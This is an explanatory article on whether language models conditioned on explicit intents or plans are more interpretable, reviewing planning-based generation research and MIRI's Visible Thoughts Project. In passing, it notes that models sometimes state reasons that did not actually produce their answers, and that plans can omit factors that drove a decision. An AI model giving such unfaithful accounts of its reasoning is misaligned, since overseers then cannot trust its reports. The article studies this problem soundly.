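# Whether conditioning language models on an explicit intent or plan makes them more interpretable

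## What it means to condition a language model on an intent or plan

A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Chatbots and writing assistants use such models to produce a reply one small piece at a time. This procedure doesn't require deciding beforehand what the reply should achieve or which points it should make. Some systems first produce a representation of the text's purpose (an intent) or of its contents and their order (a plan), and then write from it. *Controllable Text Generation for Open-Domain Creativity and Fairness* (2022) traces the idea of planning content before writing to the late 1970s. Most builders of such systems want more accurate or better organised text, but several also claim that the extra step makes the system easier to understand. That claim is disputed, partly because people use "plan" and "understand" to mean different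 things.

### One step or two

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives the bare definition: a language model is a conditional distribution over the next token, given the tokens before it. Multiplying these probabilities together yields the probability of a whole text. If $c$ stands for the context, meaning everything that precedes the new text (a question, earlier turns of a conversation, standing rules), then

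$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid c, x_1 \ldots x_{i-1}).$$

The program writes by drawing $x_1$, adding it to the context, drawing $x_2$, and continuing until it draws an end marker. This procedure doesn't require a plan for where the text is heading, or output one. The network may still represent something like a plan internally. Andreas argues that models sometimes represent the beliefs, desires and intentions of a likely author.

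A plan-conditioned model splits the job. A planner draws a plan $z$, and a writer then draws the text with the plan in view:

$$z \sim p(z \mid c), \qquad x \sim p(x \mid c, z).$$

Anyone who ignores $z$ and looks only at the texts sees draws from

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p(x \mid c, z).$$

Averaging $p(x \mid c, z)$ over plans gives an ordinary distribution over texts, because the writer's probabilities add up to 1 over all texts for each fixed $z$, and the plan probabilities $p(z \mid c)$ also add up to 1. Nobody can therefore tell from the outputs alone whether a system planned. Any ordinary language model can also be written as a plan-conditioned one whose writer ignores the plan, so that $p(x \mid c, z) = p(x \mid c)$ for every $z$. So the plan can add to understanding only if the particular $z$ is recorded and the text depends on it. Plan dependence is how much the text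 changes when someone edits the plan and holds everything else fixed, and it is zero for a writer that ignores its plan.

In practice, almost nobody computes the sum over all possible plans. *Data-to-text Generation with Variational Sequential Planning* (Puduppully, Fu and Lapata, 2022) generates baseball reports from tables of statistics, and its plan chooses one item from a pool of candidates for each paragraph. The reports average 15 paragraphs, so a pool of 50 candidates, for example, would allow about $3 \times 10^{25}$ plans. The system therefore picks one plan and writes from it. *DYPLOC* (2021) is an exception. It sums over a limited set of content items, computing each next-word probability as a weighted average across them, with weights that change from word to word. Such a system never commits to one plan, so someone inspecting it would find only a table of weights.

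The summed distribution is also different from the one the model would have without a plan. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the reasoning that a model writes before its answer as $z$, and distinguishes the sum over all such reasoning from the probabilities the same model gives when it answers directly. Adding a planning step can change what a system writes, as well as leave a record of the plan.

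Planning need not finish before writing starts. Puduppully and colleagues alternate the two: their model selects a plan for one paragraph, writes the paragraph, and selects the next plan in light of what is already on the page. With $t$ counting paragraphs,

$$p(x, z \mid c) = \prod_t p(z^t \mid x^{<t}, z^{<t}, c)\; p(x^t \mid x^{<t}, z^{1:t}, c).$$

They argue that planning during writing is less rigid than fixing everything in advance. But someone inspecting the plan can't see all of it until the text is nearly done, and its later parts partly result from the earlier text.

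Most writer models receive the context as well as the plan, because a plan used alone would have to be accurate and complete. Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, rejected a pipeline for summarising documents in which the writer would receive only the plan, both for this reason and because any error in the plan would carry over into the summary. Their model writes the plan and continues straight into the summary, with the document still available. This probably improves quality, but it also lets the model use things from the document that the plan never mentions.

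Training such a model requires texts paired with plans, which ordinary collections of text don't contain. Narayan and colleagues derived plans from finished texts. For a short passage about the Shelby Mustang, a car, a question generator produced 18 question-answer pairs. Filters reduced these to four by removing pairs whose answers did not fit, keeping at most one pair per claim, and dropping overlaps. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, take a similar approach to web text, which they regard as the product of thinking that its writers left out. They had one model write the missing thoughts and trained a small model on the enriched text. The small model scored 25.4% on MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, compared with 5.7% when trained on the raw text. The added thoughts therefore contain useful information, but they are a model's reconstructions,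 and the better score is not evidence that the writers had similar thoughts.

### What a plan looks like and who supplies it

Almost anything can play the part of $z$, so long as a writer can use it:

- Game moves: Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, writes its messages to other players from moves that a planning module has picked.
- Ordered facts: in the baseball system each plan item points to a player, a team or an inning, and Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2021), in *Plan-then-Generate*, use plans to control sentence structure when turning data into text.
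- Keywords: the story generator of Jhamtani and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2020), in *Narrative Text Generation with a Latent Discrete Plan*, samples one anchor word for each sentence before it writes the story.
- Question-answer pairs: the Mustang plan includes "In what year was the fifth generation of the Ford Mustang introduced?" with the answer 2005.
- A sentence of intent: a prompt in *Large Language Models as Theory of Mind Aware Generative Agents* (2025) states a character's belief, desire and intention, and then requests the character's next line.
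- Learned codes: the plan is a number or vector that training has produced, such as the label of a cluster of similar sentences in Cornille, Mai and colleagues (2024), *End-to-end Planner Training for Language Modeling*, or the vectors that a separate decoder turns into words in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026).

The intent or plan can come from a person, a separate program or the language model itself. In *IGA* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a writing assistant, the user puts tags into a draft that call for a description, a contrast or a rephrasing, and the model fills in the text. *Text-Blueprint* (Huot, Maynez and colleagues, 2023) lets a user change a summary by editing its question-answer plan. A separate program does the planning in Cicero and in the system of Cornille and colleagues, whose earlier work found a planner inside the language model less flexible and less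 effective than one outside it. The blueprint model writes both the plan and the text. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (Hwang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that merely prompting a model to write down mental states between turns of a dialogue helped it reach its conversational goals.

How well we can explain a plan depends partly on where it came from. A person can say why they chose a plan, though they may be wrong. A separate planner can record the options it scored. When the same model writes both the plan and the text, the plan is also a product of next-token prediction, and why the model wrote it is as open a question as why it wrote the text.

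### Intent, plan, and what people confuse them with

An intent describes what a text should achieve or convey, and a plan describes what it will say and in what order. Before each reply, the counselling system *PsyProbe* (2026) records an intent in the form of a therapeutic goal (for instance, exploring how a problem affects someone's functioning), then a plan listing the key points to address, then hints on style. Different plans can serve the same intent. Puduppully and colleagues note that a baseball report that opened with the winning pitcher could as plausibly have opened with a high-scoring batter. One plan can also serve different intents. An apology followed by a refund may be meant to keep a customer or to head off a lawsuit, so someone who sees only the plan still has to guess its purpose.

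In work on chatbots, "intent" usually means what the user wants. *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (2024) describes an assistant with a parser that works out the user's request, a policy that selects the assistant's own acts, and a generator that writes the reply. Only the selected acts are a plan for the reply. The parser's output is information about the user, so it belongs with the context. One prompt in *DEMO* (2024) has a model label the intent behind an existing utterance, while another has it generate dialogue from a given goal. Only the second is conditioning in the sense used here, because the model is given the intent and produces the text from it.

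An instruction in a prompt ("be polite, stay under 100 words") is also part of the context. Somebody usually writes it before the exchange begins, and it stays the same from one reply to the next, whereas a planner picks $z$ for one particular text. A single reply can depend on both. In *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (2024), a "Talker" model produces each utterance from the conversation, its instructions, and the latest beliefs that a separate "Reasoner" has stored in memory. Instructions and plans can be hard to tell apart because a plan often reaches the writer as one more line of the prompt. The prompt for an emotional-support agent in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) includes a "target strategy" and forbids the writer to name or explain it, so somebody who reads only the replies never sees it. The strategy is a plan because an earlier step picked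 it for that turn and could have picked another. By the same standard, a person who types "apologise first, then offer a refund" has supplied a plan.

Step-by-step reasoning is the hardest case to classify. Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and Zhou and colleagues' formula for this has the same structure as the planner and the writer. But reasoning counts as a plan only to the extent that the later text depends on it. Reasoning written after a reply cannot be a plan for that reply, even if it reads like one, because the reply is already complete. In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, for example, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a customer-service model for ByteDance that can either reason and then reply, or reply and then reason. Replying first is about two to two and a half times faster, and the operator can cut the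 reasoning off.

Text also doesn't count as a plan just because it comes first. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) reran a model 50 times from each step of its written solutions and measured how much each step changed the chance of reaching the same answer. In one geometry problem, two steps that each suggested a possible earlier mistake looked interchangeable, but one left the chance of reaching the same answer unchanged and the other raised it from about 52% to about 94%. If a plan is text that later text comes from, only the second step acted as one, and its wording did not reveal this.

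### Three senses of "interpretable"

In the weakest sense, a plan is interpretable if a person can read it. A list of questions and answers qualifies, but a cluster number doesn't until someone works out what the cluster contains. Readability also depends on the reader. A list of Diplomacy moves, for example, is readable to people who play Diplomacy. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) reports an argument by Zhou and Danks that interpretability exists only for a particular audience, whether engineers, users or the people a system affects.

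A more demanding sense is that a person can predict the text from the plan. Researchers call the general property simulatability. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measures it with a stand-in model that learns to predict the original model's outputs with the help of explanations. The score is its accuracy minus that of a stand-in without them. The equivalent for plans is how much better somebody guesses the text, or some feature of it, from $c$ and $z$ than from $c$ alone. The subtraction matters because, if every complaint gets an apology, the plan "apologise" predicts the apology perfectly but no better than the complaint alone does.

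In the strongest sense, the plan is faithful, meaning that it states the considerations that actually produced the text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that most definitions of faithfulness are informal, and replaces them with two conditions for explanations that score parts of the input. The scores must predict, within a set tolerance, the effects of intervening on the model, and the interventions must be of a kind that occurred in training. Both conditions also apply to plans. The second matters because if an experimenter inserts a plan that no planner would produce, any odd behaviour by the writer is weak evidence of how it normally works.

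Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, instead call reasoning faithful if another model of similar ability, given the reasoning but not the answer, reaches the same conclusion. This is a useful test of whether the reasoning predicts the answer, but reasoning could lead every reader to an answer that the model had reached some other way.

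A plan such as "respond helpfully" is readable but predicts very little of the text, and learned codes can predict a text well but mean nothing to a reader. Puduppully and colleagues say that a plan makes generation more interpretable because differences in the output trace back to differences in the plan. Their claim is about the link from plan to text, but a faithful plan must also show what produced the plan.

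An audit examines what a model did and why, using records or tests. The records are the context, the text, and the plan if there is one. To test the system, an auditor changes something and runs it again.

### A reply to a complaint

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop to say that her kettle arrived cracked, she wants a refund, and she will post a review tonight. The shop's rules, which are also in the model's context, require a photograph before any refund.

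An ordinary language model reads all this and samples a reply one token at a time, opening with an apology and ending with a promise of an immediate refund. An inspector can see the context, the reply and, if the operator allows it, the probability of each token, which is enough to tell that the reply breaks the rule. Gao and colleagues built a test set of 1,000 such hazards from a real service's records, including 618 about admitting the platform's liability and 138 about promising too much. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made errors of this kind in 40.6% of cases. A judge model that evaluates the response detected them with 91.7% accuracy against human labels, so catching a bad reply mostly does not require a plan.

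Explaining why the model broke the rule is harder. The model may have failed to register the rule, or given it too little weight, or it may have written "refund" after "sorry" because the words so often occur together. The transcript is consistent with all three explanations. The inspector can run the model another 100 times and find the forbidden promise in, say, 14 replies, but this only measures how often the model breaks the rule, not why.

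Suppose a planner first writes an intent ("keep the customer, stay within the refund rule") and a plan ("apologise; ask for a photograph; promise a refund once it arrives"), and a writer produces the reply from them. With invented numbers, say the planner picks this plan 90% of the time and "refund now" the other 10%. The writer follows either plan 95% of the time, and when it departs from the photograph plan, it wrongly promises an immediate refund. The chance of a forbidden promise is $0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 0.14$, the same 14 in 100 as before, as the sum over plans requires. But the inspector can now see from the log that about two thirds of the bad replies began with a bad plan and one third with a writer that departed from a good one, and those faults need different repairs. Unlike with an ordinary model, the inspector can also change "ask for a photograph" to "offer a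 replacement", leave everything else alone, and see whether the reply follows.

The plan may still leave out a factor that influenced the decision. Suppose the reason given in one of the "refund now" plans is that the item arrived damaged, with no mention of the review. To find out whether the threat of a review played a part, the inspector has to delete the threat from the customer's message, run the planner again many times, and count how often it still picks "refund now". If the count falls sharply, the plan was unfaithful, even though it was readable and predicted the reply. The inspector could have run the same test on the ordinary model by deleting the threat and counting the refunds.

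## The case for explicit plans

An explicit plan comes before the text, so someone can read and correct it before any text reaches a reader. The model writes from the plan, so a change to the plan should produce a matching change in the text. The plan also stays in the log, so an inspector can compare it with the text and could, for example, check the moves Cicero chose against the messages it sent.

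Most people who argue that plans make language models more interpretable build planning systems themselves, usually to get better text. Narayan and colleagues, who plan summaries as questions and answers, say that ordinary models make it hard to "examine model decisions and attribute errors to specific components", and they present planning as a way to make generation "less opaque and more grounded". Huot and colleagues, who built a web tool that uses the same kind of plan, repeat that phrase and argue that a model without a plan gives its user no details about "why certain pieces of information were included".

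People can also edit one line of a plan to change a single text, whereas a change to the standing instructions affects other texts too. They can then see what the edited line did. This works only if the planner produces plans that people can read and the writer follows them.

### Teaching a model to plan

Su and colleagues wanted a system that turns a table into a sentence and lets the user control the order of the information. One of their tables records that Alma Jodorowsky played Evelyn in the 2016 film Kids in Love. Someone who asks who played Evelyn expects a sentence that opens with Evelyn, while someone who asks which part Jodorowsky played expects the same fact in a sentence that opens with Jodorowsky.

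In the PlanGen system, a plan is an ordered list of column names. The training data contained tables and human-written sentences but no plans, so a program derived a plan from each sentence by listing, in order, the column name of each phrase that came from the table. For example, "Alma Jodorowsky played Evelyn in Kids in Love" became Name, Role, Title.

The planner reads a table using BERT, an older language model that turns text into lists of numbers. It then gives each column a position in the sentence or the label "omit". For a table with the columns Year, Name, Role, Notes and Title, it might output 3, 1, 2, omit, 4, which means Name, Role, Year, Title. It scores complete orderings instead of choosing each position separately:

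$$P(Y \mid H) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i \Phi_{y_i}(h_i) + \sum_{i \ge 2} M_{y_{i-1},\,y_i}\Big).$$

Here $h_i$ is the encoding of column $i$, $\Phi$ scores how well that column suits position $y_i$, $M$ scores the positions of neighbouring columns as a pair, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Because the planner predicts positions rather than names, it can order columns whose names never appeared in training. It also assigns a probability to every ordering, so an inspector could in principle see which other orderings were almost as probable as the chosen one.

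The writer, a small model called BART, receives the table and the plan side by side and learns to reproduce the human sentence. That objective rewards the model one token at a time and doesn't check the order of the whole sentence. After 10,000 training steps, Su and colleagues therefore added 5,000 more with a further objective. The model samples a sentence $S'$, the same program recovers a plan $C'$ from it, and the model receives the reward

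$$R = B(S, S') + B(C, C'),$$

where $S$ is the human sentence, $C$ is the plan that the writer was given, and $B$ is BLEU, a standard score for how many short sequences two texts share. The second term pays the writer for following the plan. With plans taken from the human sentences, the match between plan and output rose from 75.6 to 80.3 out of 100. A model with neither plans nor this extra training scored 43.9.

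PlanGen's plans cover order and selection but leave out content, since "Role" doesn't specify which role. The blueprints of Narayan and colleagues include content too. They draw on Questions Under Discussion, a linguistic theory that treats each assertion in a text as the answer to an implicit question. A blueprint lists these questions with their answers. The theory also helps explain one of the filters that cut the 18 candidate pairs for the Shelby Mustang to four. When several questions fit one claim, the program keeps the one whose answer comes last in the claim, because writers tend to put new information at the end.

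The result is a set of triples, each containing a source document $d$, a blueprint $b$ and a summary $s$. Narayan and colleagues trained three main versions of their model on these triples.

- **Global:** the model reads the document, writes the entire blueprint, and continues into the summary, following $p(b \mid d)\,p(s \mid b, d)$.
- **Answers only:** the model plans with a list of answers and writes the summary from it. In a separate pass, it then generates the questions that go with the answers.
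- **Sentence by sentence:** the model writes a small blueprint for one sentence, writes the sentence, and moves on. It sees its earlier sentences but not its earlier blueprints:

$$p(b, s \mid d) = \prod_i p(b_i \mid s_{<i}, d)\; p(s_i \mid b_i, s_{<i}, d).$$

Only the global version produces a complete plan before any of the text. In the answers-only version, the model writes the questions after the summary, so they have no influence on it. A reader can't tell from the finished blueprint that the questions came later.

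A global plan also makes the output much longer. Including the blueprint increased the average target from 114 words to 273 for answers to search queries, and from 127 words to 598 for summaries of television episodes. The model could write at most 512 tokens, so the global version sometimes had too little room left for the summary. Current models can write much longer outputs, so this problem probably matters less now.

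In *Explanatory Summarization with Discourse-Driven Planning* (2025), Liu, Yu and colleagues used plans that cover only the explanations in a text. They summarized scientific papers for the general public, and such summaries contain many more explanations than summaries for experts. One summary compares the cerebellum, a part of the brain, to a coach who adjusts the timing of actions after seeing earlier ones. They found the explanations in human-written summaries with a parser that labels how each piece of text relates to its neighbours, keeping four of its 18 kinds of relation: background, elaboration, explanation and comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote the question that each explanation answers, and the questions, in order, became the plan.

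Liu and colleagues left the answers out of their question-based plans, so the plan doesn't fix how the summary explains something. This also changes what a reader learns from the plan. About 66% of their questions were how or why questions, while 82% of the questions from a blueprint model trained on the same papers were what or who questions. They tested one version in which a single model writes the plan and then the summary, and another in which a separate planner passes its questions to the writer. The version with the separate planner did slightly better on most measures.

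Because all these training plans come from finished texts, nothing in the data records what the human authors planned.

### Comparing the plan with the text

Su and colleagues asked three graders to judge how accurately 200 PlanGen sentences followed their plans, on a scale from 0 to 2. The sentences scored 1.742 when the plans came from PlanGen's own planner. Human-written sentences scored 1.753 against plans that a program had extracted from them. PlanGen's sentence generator therefore followed its plans about as well as the measurement could detect, and the human sentences fell a quarter of a point short of 2 because the program made errors in extracting their plans.

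Blueprints allow a finer check, because a reader can look for each of the blueprint's questions in the summary. Narayan and colleagues had three trained annotators do this for 100 examples from each of three datasets: answers to search queries, openings of Wikipedia articles, and summaries of television episodes. They also used a separate model to estimate what share of summary sentences the source document supports. On other summaries, they had found a rank correlation of 0.77 between the scores of a model of this kind and human judgements. All the systems build on LongT5, a Google model with 3 billion parameters.

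| Version | Supported sentences, queries (%) | Supported, Wikipedia (%) | Supported, television (%) | Plan items missing from summary, queries (%) | Missing, Wikipedia (%) | Missing, television (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 82.5 | 56.1 | 8.4 | – | – | – |
| Global | 83.6 | 60.6 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 26.6 |
| Answers only | 83.4 | 52.1 | 9.6 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 63.0 |
| Sentence by sentence | 84.8 | 64.4 | 20.8 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 12.0 |

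The sentence-by-sentence version made the most factual summaries on every dataset, and its lead over the model without a plan was always statistically significant. But the answers-only version did worse than the model without a plan on Wikipedia openings, so having a plan was not enough. Every system scored low on the television dataset. Scripts convey much of the plot indirectly through dialogue, so the checking model may miss support that a human viewer would see.

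These results support the claim that the text mostly follows the plan, but they also show a problem with relying on the plan to preview the text. The version with the best factuality, and the best adherence on two datasets, does not have a complete plan until the summary is nearly finished. Its plans are also harder to read. Annotators judged 40% of its question-answer pairs redundant for search queries and 82% for television episodes, and rated its plans less coherent than those of the global version. The redundancy comes partly from the training plans. For television episodes, annotators judged 96% of the pairs redundant even in plans extracted from human summaries.

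Narayan and colleagues also claim that a blueprint explains the model's output because "if the plan is erroneous, then the summary will be too". In one of their examples, a generated article about the novelist Abraham Verghese states that his Cutting for Stone won the Man Booker Prize in 2007, when the winner was Anne Enright. The plan for that sentence consists of the question "In what year did Cutting for Stone win the Man Booker Prize?" and the answer 2007. The false claim was already in the plan when the model began the sentence, so the error came from planning, not wording. A reader would still need to know who won the prize to notice the error, and the plan doesn't show where the model got the idea.

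Readers did not consistently prefer the planned summaries. For search queries, annotators chose the summary from the model without a plan as the best 49% of the time, compared with 39% for the global version and 30% for the sentence-by-sentence version. A planned version came first on the other two datasets, but not by a significant margin. If this is typical, an operator who wants readable plans may sometimes have to accept text that people like slightly less.

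Liu and colleagues found clearer benefits with newer models. They trained Mistral-7B with and without plans on three collections of scientific papers. One measure, VeriScore, rates how well outside sources support a text's claims on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores were 0.56 to 0.58 without a plan, 0.71 to 0.75 with the separate planner, and 0.81 to 0.87 for human-written summaries. In a human evaluation of 15 papers, the planned summaries also beat those of the other models on every criterion. The judges were postgraduate students of computer science or computational linguistics, so their ratings of accessibility may not transfer to the general public.

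### Editing the plan

A plan and its text may match only because the planner and the writer both worked from the same document, so comparing them can't show that the plan shaped the text. Editing the plan while leaving the document unchanged tests whether it did.

Narayan and colleagues automated one such edit. A program deletes every question-answer pair that the source document can't support, and the model writes a new summary from the remaining pairs. On Wikipedia openings, the share of supported sentences rose from 60.6% to 64.4% with the global version. On television episodes, it rose from 20.8% to 24.1% with the sentence-by-sentence version. Overlap with human summaries fell a little, which is unsurprising because the new summaries covered less. So checking the plan can improve the text before anyone reads it, as supporters of plans hope.

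They also give examples of plans edited by hand. When asked about the difference between two kinds of bulldog, the model planned a garbled question about a breed that is "no longer extinct". A user corrected that question and replaced another with one about the breed's purpose. The new summary then described an extinct dog bred for fighting in public arenas.

Huot and colleagues built Text-Blueprint to let ordinary users do this in a web browser. The user types a question, and the system finds relevant web pages and shows a summary beside its blueprint. Clicking on a pair removes it from the blueprint and produces a new summary. For the query "Why is the sky blue?", the first pair was wrong. An automatic filter would probably have kept it, because it was fluent and its answer appeared in the source pages. When the user removed it, the error disappeared from the summary. The user could also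 change the summary's length and subject by including or leaving out the pairs about orange skies at sunset.

Users can also add questions, such as follow-ups about the Titanic. Because users often won't know the answers, Huot and colleagues trained another version whose plans contain only questions. These plans are easier to edit but less informative to read, because wrong answers no longer appear in them.

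The evidence for the tool consists of examples like these. Huot and colleagues left a quantitative evaluation of human edits to future work and did not measure whether people who used the tool understood the model better, so "less opaque" describes only what the interface lets people do.

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of editing plans by deleting every question that called for one type of explanation. The figures below are for the version of their system with a separate planner, run on SciNews, a collection of papers paired with news-style summaries. They show the share of text segments in the generated summaries that serve each purpose.

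| Type of explanation | Share with the full plan (%) | Share after deleting its questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 4.18 | 1.07 |
| Comparison | 2.60 | 0.33 |
| Elaboration | 6.39 | 1.20 |
| Explanation | 7.88 | 2.11 |

Deleting the questions removed between 73% and 87% of the matching text. This is direct evidence that the text depends on the plan, and some of the best available for this kind of system. The writer still produced the other 13% to 27% unprompted, because it also reads the paper. Liu and colleagues identified the explanations by automatic parsing, so parsing mistakes affect these counts somewhat. In another test, they replaced all the questions with irrelevant ones, and the quality of the summaries dropped substantially.

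Some edits work less well. When Su and colleagues shuffled PlanGen's plans at random, the graders' score for following the plan fell from 1.742 to 1.552. One shuffled plan produced a sentence about a football game that names the winning team twice. Su and colleagues suggest that random orders contain patterns that were rare or absent in the writer's training data. This is an example of the previous section's condition that interventions should resemble what occurred in training.

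Still, the shuffled plans produced sentences that were almost as faithful to the table (1.778 out of 2, against 1.794) and much more varied. Su and colleagues scored how similar five sentences for the same table were to each other, with 100 meaning identical. Sentences from five shuffled plans scored 25.9, while five from a model 20 times larger, without a plan, scored 83.7 under the most varied of the standard methods they tried. For the football table in the example above, the larger model mostly moved the date around and never mentioned the score of the game.

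Separating the intent from the text also gives an operator more control over how a model's replies vary. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting, makes a language model's unlikely choices more common. With a single temperature for the whole reply, the operator has to choose between replies that resemble each other and replies that may wander. If the model states its intent first, the operator can sample the intent at a high temperature and the text at a low one, which should give replies that differ in purpose but are each coherent. The split also helps an inspector, who can compare the stated intents of two different replies to the same question. With an ordinary model, the difference might come from any of several hundred small choices between tokens.

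### Asking a model to state its intent

PlanGen and the blueprint models needed special training data. Current chat models will write a plan when asked, so explicit planning takes very little effort. *SWI* ("Speaking with Intent"; Yin, Hwang and Carenini, 2025) tested this with a prompt that tells the model to state its intent before each sentence, make each intent explain the sentence that follows, enclose the intents in tags, and finish with a clearly marked answer. The model therefore plans one step at a time, as in the sentence-by-sentence blueprints.

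Yin and colleagues wrote that the stated intent "encapsulates the model's underlying intention". Most of their evidence concerns performance. In the first version of the paper, they tested LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on mathematics problems ranging from school to competition level. The average score rose from 51.74% to 55.08%. The gain on the competition problems was 2.77 points, or about three more correct answers out of 100, which is too few to mean much alone. The gains of about three points on each of the larger sets of school problems are more informative because each set has over 1,200 problems.

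Among the other prompts compared, asking the model to "think step by step" averaged 52.98%. Telling it to devise a complete plan and then carry it out averaged 49.45%, which is worse than using no special prompt. Asking it to analyse the question's intent, search for relevant information, and reason step by step did best, with 55.50%. The prompt that would have let a person read the full plan before the solution began was therefore the least useful to this model. It's hard to know how far this generalises, since a small model may write poor plans or fail to carry out good ones.

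On eight sets of multiple-choice questions the average rose much more, from 51.57% to 61.65%. Part of that gain looks suspicious because the model without intents scored below chance on the two sets with the largest increases, LogiQA (20.74% to 33.03%) and SIQA (29.58% to 46.37%). Random guessing would score about 25% on LogiQA, which offers four options per question, and about 33% on SIQA, which offers three. Something other than weak reasoning probably lowered the scores without intents, possibly the scoring method, which picks the option the model rates most likely to follow its own output instead of reading off the model's answer. The other six sets still improved by an average of 8.6 points, so the scoring on these two sets can't explain the entire effect.

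Yin and colleagues also asked people to rate the intents for coherence, effectiveness and interpretability. They report that the evaluators largely agreed on the quality of the intents, particularly for mathematics, and in the published version they present these evaluations as verifying all three properties. This is good evidence that the intents are interpretable in the weakest sense described in the previous section, which is that people can read them and find them sensible.

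Ratings like these don't test whether the intents affected the sentences that followed. Raters judge whether an intent fits its sentence, and it usually will, because the prompt tells the model to make the intent explain the sentence. To show that the sentences depend on the intents, an experimenter would have to replace an intent and check whether the next sentence changed. To show that intents help people predict the output, the experimenter would have to give raters the intent without the sentence, ask them to guess what came next, and compare their guesses with those of a group that saw only the question. Neither the ratings nor the higher scores show that the stated intent is the model's real reason, and models sometimes state reasons that didn't produce their answers.

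### Thoughts written by human authors

In 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment organisation, announced the Visible Thoughts Project, the most direct attempt to test whether plans make language models easier to understand. The hypothesis was that training models to produce visible thoughts would make them more understandable and perhaps also more capable, though capability was not the goal.

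The project used text adventures like AI Dungeon, in which the player types an action and the program, as "dungeon master", describes what happens next. MIRI asked people to write such stories along with the dungeon master's thoughts. Each step would contain about 250 words of thoughts, about 50 words of story, and a short action from the player. MIRI's example opens at a magical academy, where the player hears a shout. According to the thoughts, it came from Morven, a student and Fire mage who has just found a zombie and is about to attack it with fire. The player reads only that a friend recognises Morven's voice and hopes nobody sets the academy on fire. Someone with access to the thoughts can predict what the player will find.

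MIRI's guidelines for writers divide thoughts into two kinds, named after the Sherlock Holmes stories. Watsonian thoughts concern events inside the fictional world, such as why the characters would meet a thief in an alley. Doylist thoughts concern the story as something an author is making, for instance that the characters need a clue and the plot needs some action. Doylist thoughts often state an intent for the passage, which a blueprint doesn't. MIRI wanted thoughts that would "play an active role in constructing the output", not explanations written afterwards. The data would therefore have differed from plans that programs extract from finished text, provided the writers recorded what they were actually thinking.

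MIRI planned to retrain a large model, such as GPT-3, in two modes. If $h_t$ is the story so far, including earlier thoughts, $z_t$ the next thoughts and $x_t$ the next passage, the two modes would minimise

$$-\log p(z_t \mid h_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\log p(x_t \mid h_t, z_t).$$

The planner and the writer from the previous section are both learned from human examples. Under MIRI's proposed criteria for judging the result, an untrained observer should be able to use the thoughts to predict how the story will develop in the near future and sometimes to answer questions about why something happened. Operators who dislike a development should also be able to change the thoughts and get a different story in a controllable way.

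These tests are more demanding than those in most of the work on plans. In the human evaluations of PlanGen and the blueprints, annotators saw the plan and the text together, so they judged whether the two agreed rather than making predictions. Liu and colleagues' deletions resemble MIRI's second test, but they concern types of explanation rather than the course of a story.

Nate Soares, who wrote MIRI's announcement of the project, had little hope for alignment strategies that depend on AI systems having readable thoughts, but he wanted evidence on how far current systems could work that way. He also wrote that the project would not constrain how the model produced its thoughts internally. Even a complete success would therefore have shown that the thoughts controlled the story, but not how the model produced them.

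MIRI set aside $1.2 million in prizes for about 100 stories of 1,000 steps each, roughly 30 million words or 20 years of work for one author. By January 2022 it had a successful partial story to show to other authors. In March 2023 it replaced the original prize of $20,000 per story with $10 per step for new stories, and in October 2023 it stopped recruiting writers. MIRI's announcement says the project closed on 31 May 2024. The project page gives the year as 2023, but lists the closure after the October 2023 notice, so 2024 is almost certainly correct. Neither source reports that MIRI trained a model on the stories or ran either test.

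## The case for reading intent inside ordinary language models

Some researchers think that an ordinary language model already does some planning without writing out a plan. They argue that a model trained only to predict text infers what the writer is trying to do, and sometimes chooses a word well before producing it. On this view, anyone interpreting the model should examine its activations, the lists of numbers its network computes for each token, because blueprints and visible thoughts don't show them.

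### What text alone can teach

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, deny that such a model could learn anything about intent. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents,

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

which contains a pair $(e, i)$ whenever people can use the expression $e$ to convey the intent $i$. To understand an expression is to get from $e$ to $i$. Intents are about things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A language model's training data contains many expressions and no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it gives too little information to learn $M$.

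Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often wrote that when A mentioned ropes and nails. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus can't give a useful answer. Bender and Koller argue that the earlier replies worked only because A assumed that a person with intents had sent them, and supplied the meaning herself.

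Andreas argues that models can learn about intent from text in a narrower sense. He starts from the belief-desire-intention model, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An agent has beliefs $B$ about the world and desires $D$ about how it should turn out. These lead to an intention $I$, and the intention leads to an utterance $U$:

$$(B, D) \sim p_{\text{agent}}, \qquad I \sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot \mid B, D), \qquad U \sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot \mid I).$$

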